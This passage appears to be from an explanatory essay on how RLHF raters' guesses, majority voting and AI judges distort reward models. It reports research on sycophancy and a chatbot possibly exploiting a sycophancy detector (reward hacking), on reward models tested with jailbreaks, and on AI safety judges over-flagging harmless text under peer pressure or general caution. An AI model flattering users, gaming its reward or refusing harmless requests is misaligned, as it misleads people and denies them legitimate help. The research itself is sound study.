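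Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the usual training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against all the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Guesses create a similar problem, because the question a rater chose to answer is also hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention that raters may interpret the instructions differently without anyone recording it.

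Their experiment used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters had chosen the more helpful response for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without including in the combined model's input which instruction applied. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

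| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

This experiment is good evidence that mixing answers to two questions can distort a reward model. But the raters weren't guessing about each other, and the two sets of answers came from two official instructions. The experiment also doesn't show how often raters answer the wrong question.

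The researchers propose having the reward model give each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for both together. They could detect the hidden context from the low figure without anyone labeling it. Developers can also judge a response by the bottom of its range, so that it has to do well under both standards. In another version, this reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on ordinary prompts.

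The method relies on finding disagreement, which guessing can hide. In the goldfish example, the chance that two raters disagree falls from 48% to 32% when half the answers are guesses. A client using this method might conclude that the labels contained less hidden context than before, although half of them were now answers to a different question.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe raters who misreport to influence the result rather than to fit in. Suppose a rater likes poem A best, then B, then C, and B is A's main rival. The rater can help A by choosing C over B, which lowers B's Borda count. The rater would have to care which poem wins, and one person's choices rarely matter much in a large dataset. But such a rater may choose against the expected answer, so misreporting does not always increase agreement.

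### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. They divide responses to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. If the agreeing responses have a higher average reward, a small amount of training makes the chatbot more sycophantic. With more training, a few responses with extremely high rewards can decide the result.

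Their analysis traces this back to the raters. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, whether the reward model favors agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, which can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose raters favor the agreeing response by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, but choose it only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because that response recommends something dangerous. The nine pairs contribute 9 × 0.405 ≈ 3.65, and the tenth contributes −4.60. The average is slightly negative, so the reward model favors correction even though agreement won nine of the ten pairs.

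To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward.

The researchers then had a chatbot generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the rest, which were the majority and where it favored correction. This is convincing evidence that the rewards influence the behavior. It also shows that optimization can make a chatbot more honest when the reward model favors correction.

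The experiment provides less evidence about the raters, because it began with finished reward models. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like a response that sounds supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may also share the user's misconception and choose the response they think is right. Neither explanation involves predicting other raters, so the result is again at most evidence of a shared cue. A rater might reward politeness because a client seems to want a friendly chatbot, but the study did not test that.

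Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses, since that person is more likely to share the mistake. Using separate raters would reduce this effect, but it would not stop raters from guessing what a client likes.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the original model. If there is one agreeing response and one correcting response, the penalty equals the gap between their rewards, so a gap of 0.85 needs a penalty of 0.85. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A client that knew raters were overrating rhyme could penalize it in the same way, but the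 client would first have to find out how much of the reward for rhyme came from guessing.

### Correcting for strict and generous raters

Raters who score responses from 0 to 100 can use the scale very differently. One person may give the two poems 90 and 80, while another gives them 50 and 40. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for this after the reward model has been trained. For each rater, the method fits

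$$\text{score} = \text{slope} \times \text{reward} + \text{offset}$$

The offset measures how generous a rater is, and the slope measures how widely their scores spread. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each one towards the average for all raters. If τ² is the true variance between raters and *V* is the error variance of one rater's estimate, that estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *V*). When τ² and *V* are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average.

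Raj tested this on 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset. The typical error in predicting a person's score fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction reduced the error even when the rewards were scrambled, because much of the gain comes from knowing that some people give high scores. Predictions got worse for about 28% of raters.

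The method can't change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as the slope is positive. The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction. More accurate scores can still matter because training depends on the size of a reward gap as well as its direction.

PEBS shows that people use rating scales differently, and this difference is separate from both guessing and cues in the responses. If a rater gives the couplets 90 and the looser poem 80 because other raters seem to like rhyme, the correction might lower the scores to 75 and 65, leaving the couplets ahead. It might remove some guessing by accident, for example if a rater gives everything high scores because the client seems to want them, but it would treat a naturally generous rater the same way.

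### What benchmarks leave out

Developers often test reward models on a benchmark of response pairs, each with one response marked as better. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the marked response. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs for prompts that combine text and images. In the paper's tests of chatbots acting as judges, the best scored 72%.

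Many of the pairs have a known answer, such as the solution to a math problem, but 654 test general preferences between two responses that are both correct or both incorrect. For these, three expert raters said which response was better or called them about equal. The researchers removed a pair if the raters gave three different answers or if most called it a tie. For the rest, they kept only the majority's choice, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish a two-to-one split from a unanimous choice.

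Removing unclear pairs makes sense if the aim is a reliable answer key. But raters who want to match each other have the most reason to look for a hint when a pair has no obvious winner. Typicality bias also matters most for these pairs because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it acts as a tiebreaker between equally good responses. A reward model could do well on this benchmark and still always prefer the most conventional of several good poems.

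The benchmark can also contain the same guesses as the training data. Suppose that 40% of raters prefer the couplets, but 70% choose them because half the answers are guesses. If the benchmark's raters behave the same way, a majority vote of three will favor the couplets 78% of the time. A reward model that prefers the couplets will then score 78% on such pairs, and one that has learned what most raters prefer will score 22%.

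There is no evidence that this happened in Multimodal RewardBench, whose raters earned $250 an hour to apply professional knowledge. However, after pilot tests, Yasunaga and colleagues revised the instructions to tell raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions rather than ambiguous points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimous agreement about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The change was probably an improvement, but the extra agreement came from the instructions, as it did with the detailed hate-speech guidelines.

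A benchmark that records only which response wins can't detect exaggeration either, because reward gaps of 0.41 and 1.39 in favor of the couplets earn the same score. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give similar gaps to pairs on which raters agreed and pairs on which they disagreed, even when the researchers trained the models on every rater's label instead of only the majority's. A chatbot trained on those rewards would learn to be equally decisive whether or not raters agreed.

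A better benchmark could keep the disputed pairs in a separate section and test whether a reward model predicts the share of raters who choose each response. The raters who label that section should not have to satisfy a reviewer or receive a bonus for agreement. Otherwise, the benchmark would reward models for predicting more precisely what raters guess others will say.

### Keeping the majority's answer or the whole distribution

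If a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, a majority label works well. When each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Keeping the minority's answers would mostly preserve errors.

The same arithmetic exaggerates a small lead when the question is one of taste. The table assumes that a company collects five answers on each of many similar pairs of poems.

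| | No guessing, 60% prefer the couplets | Half the answers are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers for the couplets | 60% | 80% |
| Reward gap if the company keeps every answer | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Majority labels for the couplets | 68% | 94% |
| Reward gap if the company keeps only majority labels | 0.77 | 2.79 |

Guessing what other raters will say and taking a majority vote therefore make each other's errors worse. If only 40% of people prefer the couplets but 70% click on them, majority labels increase the mistaken reward gap from 0.85 to 1.64.

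Keeping every answer avoids the second exaggeration, but *Diverging Preferences* found that an ordinary reward model may still treat disputed pairs like clear ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models together, so that the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If people split 60–40 in favor of the couplets, six out of ten models should give the couplets the higher reward. The paper proves that a small group of models can represent varied preferences accurately, and reports that a practical version of the training improved the match.

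This method and the ranges of rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose can preserve real disagreement, but they work from the answers raters gave, including the guesses. If guessing turned a 60–40 split into 80–20, the set of ten models that best matched the answers would have eight that favor the couplets.

A client that has measured *s* can try to undo the guesses. If all the guesses favor the couplets, the share of raters who really prefer them is

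$$p = \frac{q-s}{1-s}$$

With *q* at 80% and *s* at 50%, this gives a *p* of 60%. But the result is sensitive to errors in *s*. If the true value of *s* could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, *p* could be anywhere from 67% down to 50%, and the client wouldn't know whether the couplets had a clear lead or none. Collecting answers that need no correction is safer. A company that can't afford to do this for every pair could use the personal-taste instructions on a random sample and compare the reward model's predictions with those answers.

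Even an accurate 60–40 split doesn't settle which poem the chatbot should write. If it always writes couplets, it gives 40% of people the wrong poem. If it picks a style at random in proportion to the split, it gives people the wrong poem 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). It could also offer one of each or ask the user which style they like.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar method that needs no new training. Users ask the chatbot for five responses with a probability for each, instead of just one response. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and improved human ratings by about 26%. The method recovered about two thirds of the variety that the model had before preference training, so that training had not erased the less typical answers. But the probabilities reflect the text the original model learned from, so the greeting-card company can't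 use them to learn how many of its customers would enjoy the joke about the goldfish's memory.

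## AI judges trained to predict human labels

The greeting-card company may have thousands of poems to compare but money for only a few hundred human ratings. It could use a language model as an AI judge to compare the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers already use such models to label new datasets, correct old ones and score other models. In RLHF, an AI judge's choices can replace human raters' choices in training a reward model, or supplement a smaller set of human choices.

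The company will probably check the judge against human labels first. Suppose 60% of raters choose the couplets. A judge that always chooses the couplets matches a random rater 60% of the time. A judge that reflects the range of opinion, by choosing the couplets 60% of the time, matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Against the majority label, the first judge matches 100% of the time and the second 60%. The judge that always gives the most common answer scores higher either way, so the company will keep it.

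An AI judge trained or selected to predict human labels gives the expected answer because its developers asked for it, whereas a human rater who does so has set aside their own opinion. This does no harm if the company treats the AI's verdict as a forecast of how raters would vote, but it causes problems if the company counts the verdict as another independent opinion of the poem.

### What the alternative annotator test rewards

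Calderon and colleagues wanted a clear rule for deciding when a model can replace human raters. Their test works like this:

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they compare how well that person and the model match everyone else's labels.
3. They count the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
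4. They subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. It is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The model beats the person if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
5. They repeat this for every person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose six of ten raters choose the couplets and four choose the looser poem. If the model chooses the couplets, it ties with the six. It beats each of the other four because, with that rater excluded, the other nine chose the couplets six to three. If the model chooses the looser poem, it ties with four raters and loses to six.

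To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues also average the model's shares from step 3 over all the raters. They prove that a judge gets a perfect score of 1 by always giving the majority label, or the average rating if the labels are numbers. A judge that always picks the majority label therefore gets the same score whether the raters split 60–40 or agree unanimously. On pairs like this one, a judge that chose the couplets 60% of the time would score only 0.76.

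Rewarding this makes sense on questions where the majority label is usually right. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one of the prompts. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot conversations, much as RLHF raters do. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model can look good when compared with weak raters, and call for other methods where disagreement is a legitimate part of the task.

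*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for projects in which different people label different items. The test replaces one randomly chosen human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by no more than 10%. In the main experiment, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations and raised the panel's agreement in 49 of those 71.

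Higher agreement can mean that the model is more accurate than the person it replaced. One of the datasets, of small photographs, came with an answer key. Eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But agreement can also rise when there is no correct answer. Three raters who split 60–40 in favor of the couplets agree in 52% of pairings. Replacing one of them with a judge that always picks the couplets raises the average to 57%.

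Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people. The test also favors larger groups. In simulations with two groups of raters with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. On real ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed against the whole pool, but three of them failed against Latinx raters alone. The researchers suggest testing each group separately, or failing any model that raises agreement too much.

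They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold, so the test is least useful where a company has no answer key and most wants one.

### Predicting how far raters disagree

An AI judge could estimate that 60% of raters would choose the couplets, instead of just naming a winner, and a client could use that figure to preserve the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, make such estimates. Two of the five tasks were detecting hate speech and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The other three were recognizing positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online posts.

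The researchers got estimates in two ways. They asked a model what share of raters would give a label, or they asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the share gave a better match to the real split in 92.5% of comparisons, but asking for the most likely label was usually better for predicting the majority. A model can confidently and correctly predict which label will win without being able to predict whether the split will be 60–40 or 95–5.

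Ni and colleagues then compared ordinary RLHF models with reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, given for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. On items where at least a third of raters had disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. When asked for the most likely label, they predicted the majority label better in 62.5% of comparisons. When asked to state the share of raters instead, they did better on the majority label in only 36%.

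The researchers suggest that training on questions with a single right answer may have caused this, but they did not test that explanation. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since the RLHF models usually did better on contested items when they reasoned step by step. Larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 26 of 30 settings, but they tended to match the split in labels on contested items better in only 17.

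None of the models estimated the split well for chatbot responses. On contested pairs, the average error was between 20 and 29 percentage points, depending on the kind of model and prompt. Answering "50%" every time would have given an error of at most 17 points, because the researchers had chosen pairs with splits between one third and two thirds. The models weren't told that these pairs were contested, but a useful judge would have to detect that without being told. The reasoning models belonged to the DeepSeek-R1 family from early 2025, so current models may do better, but validating a new judge only against majority labels wouldn't show whether it does.

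### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Another way to recover different opinions is to give the model a persona, such as a woman or a conservative. In *From Self to Other* (2026), Piot and Parapar did this with three fairly small open models, Llama 3.1, Nemo and Qwen 3. The models rated online comments as hateful or not, either from the persona's own point of view or by predicting how another group would rate them. The researchers had real ratings from the same groups for comparison. The table shows the kappa between the two groups in each pair. In the last column, each persona predicts the other group's answers.

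| Pair of groups | Human raters | Nemo, own view | Llama, own view | Llama, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Llama's personas, answering for themselves, disagreed far more than real people did. When they predicted each other's answers, they agreed more than real people did on three of the five pairs. Piot and Parapar warn that agreement above the human level may mean the model understates real differences between groups.

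They suggest that Nemo may preserve those differences better, since its own-view column is mostly close to the human one. Their other results make this hard to accept. The Nemo personas agreed with each other about as often as people do, but each persona's agreement with the real answers of the opposite group was no better than chance (kappa between −0.10 and −0.02).

Llama's predictions were more informative. When a female persona predicted men's answers instead of giving her own, kappa with the men's real answers rose from 0.03 to 0.43. Across all ten directions, the predictions scored between 0.39 and 0.51, roughly the level people reached when predicting other political groups' reactions to YouTube comments. But some of the gain may only have reversed a drop in agreement caused by the personas. Without a persona, Llama's agreement with human raters was between 0.50 and 0.73, though on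 a different selection of comments.

### When AI judges see each other's answers

In some systems, several AI judges read one another's answers before voting. This can lead to herding, much as it can when people see a running vote total, so the judges may correct fewer of each other's mistakes than a client hopes.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong one. The models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. In a classic experiment with people, the comparable figure was 32%.

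Following seven unanimous peers can be reasonable, as in an information cascade, because their agreement is evidence, but that doesn't explain everything the models did. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green", conformity fell to 4.2%, although group color has no bearing on who is right. Conformity was 6.9% when the peers supposedly came from another model family. A single dissenter who gives the correct answer greatly helps people resist a majority, but it made no difference to the models if the dissenter belonged to the majority's group.

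The effect can be much larger when models judge content. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models from five families judge whether each text was safe, first alone and then after a message from six simulated peers. The table shows how often the models wrongly flagged harmless text, such as a question about how to gut a fish.

| What the models saw | Average model | Majority vote of the six |
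|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced errors in the first two cases. In the last, the message had pushed most of the models toward the wrong answer, so the vote removed the few remaining correct answers. False alarms also rose when peers abstained, so part of the change came from asking again in a different setting. The models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time, so general caution contributed too. Newer commercial models varied widely. GPT-4.1 mini switched on 8–20% of harmless items and GPT-5.4 mini on 12–58%, depending on the dataset.

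Hu and Qu wrote the peers' messages themselves, but models also abandon correct answers in real exchanges. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small model Ministral-3-8B gave up a correct answer 70% of the time after reading its peers' reasoning on a set of hard arithmetic problems. The paper attributes some of the damage to the longer prompt, regardless of what the peers wrote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate led to more unanimous wrong answers than letting each model reconsider alone.

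Discussion can also help. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), AI jurors looked for errors in other models' reasoning. They usually did better when they deliberated under a moderator than when their separate findings were combined. The jurors had specific claims to check, which may help more than seeing a list of peers' verdicts.

### Separate verdicts and mixed model families

Keeping the judges apart removes the pressure to conform, and Hu and Qu recommend considering it, but the judges still tend to make the same mistakes. When the six models in their study judged alone, the majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items, compared with the 8.6% expected if the models' mistakes had been unrelated.

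*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the formula for correlated raters given earlier, the ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

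Using different companies' models doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on questions with 100 human answers each, and found that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more closely related among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found no substantial gain from mixing models in a debate.

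These judges may have learned from similar text and human labels, or responded to the same irrelevant cues. They weren't copying each other, and the studies don't show that they were predicting other judges' verdicts. One irrelevant cue is the order of the responses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. A client can cancel out that error by showing each pair in both orders, but a preference that all the judges learned from the same raters is harder to remove.

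### From AI verdicts to the next reward model

Suppose again that only 40% of raters prefer the couplets, but 70% click on them because half the answers are guesses. The company trains an AI judge to predict the majority label and has it compare thousands of similar pairs. The judge picks the couplets every time. Because its verdicts contain no disagreement, a reward model trained on them with the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite best gap between the two rewards. The reward for couplets keeps growing until something else in the training stops it.

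Checking the new reward model against more labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those labels would contain the same guesses. If some of those raters are secretly pasting the poems into a chatbot, the check also compares one model with another.

Researchers have studied parts of this loop separately:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chatbot raters give the answer they expect from others | No direct measurement; experiments in other settings make it plausible |
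| Checks against human labels favor judges that predict the majority | Calderon and colleagues' proof for their own test |
| Models predict the winner better than the split | Ni and colleagues' comparisons, mainly for reasoning models and with the right prompt |
| AI judges repeat each other's errors | Several measurements, including Hossain and colleagues' |
| A judge's errors pass to the model trained on its verdicts | Experiments in which AI debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge |
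| The errors grow over several rounds | No measurement in any of these studies |

An experiment could track how raters' guesses about each other's answers affect a chatbot over repeated rounds of training. Researchers would collect two sets of labels for the same pairs, one with the usual instructions and one with the personal-taste instructions described earlier. They would train a judge on each set, use each judge's verdicts to train a reward model and a chatbot, and repeat the process with the new chatbots' responses. In each round, a new group of people who had nothing to gain by agreeing with each other would say which chatbot's poems they preferred.
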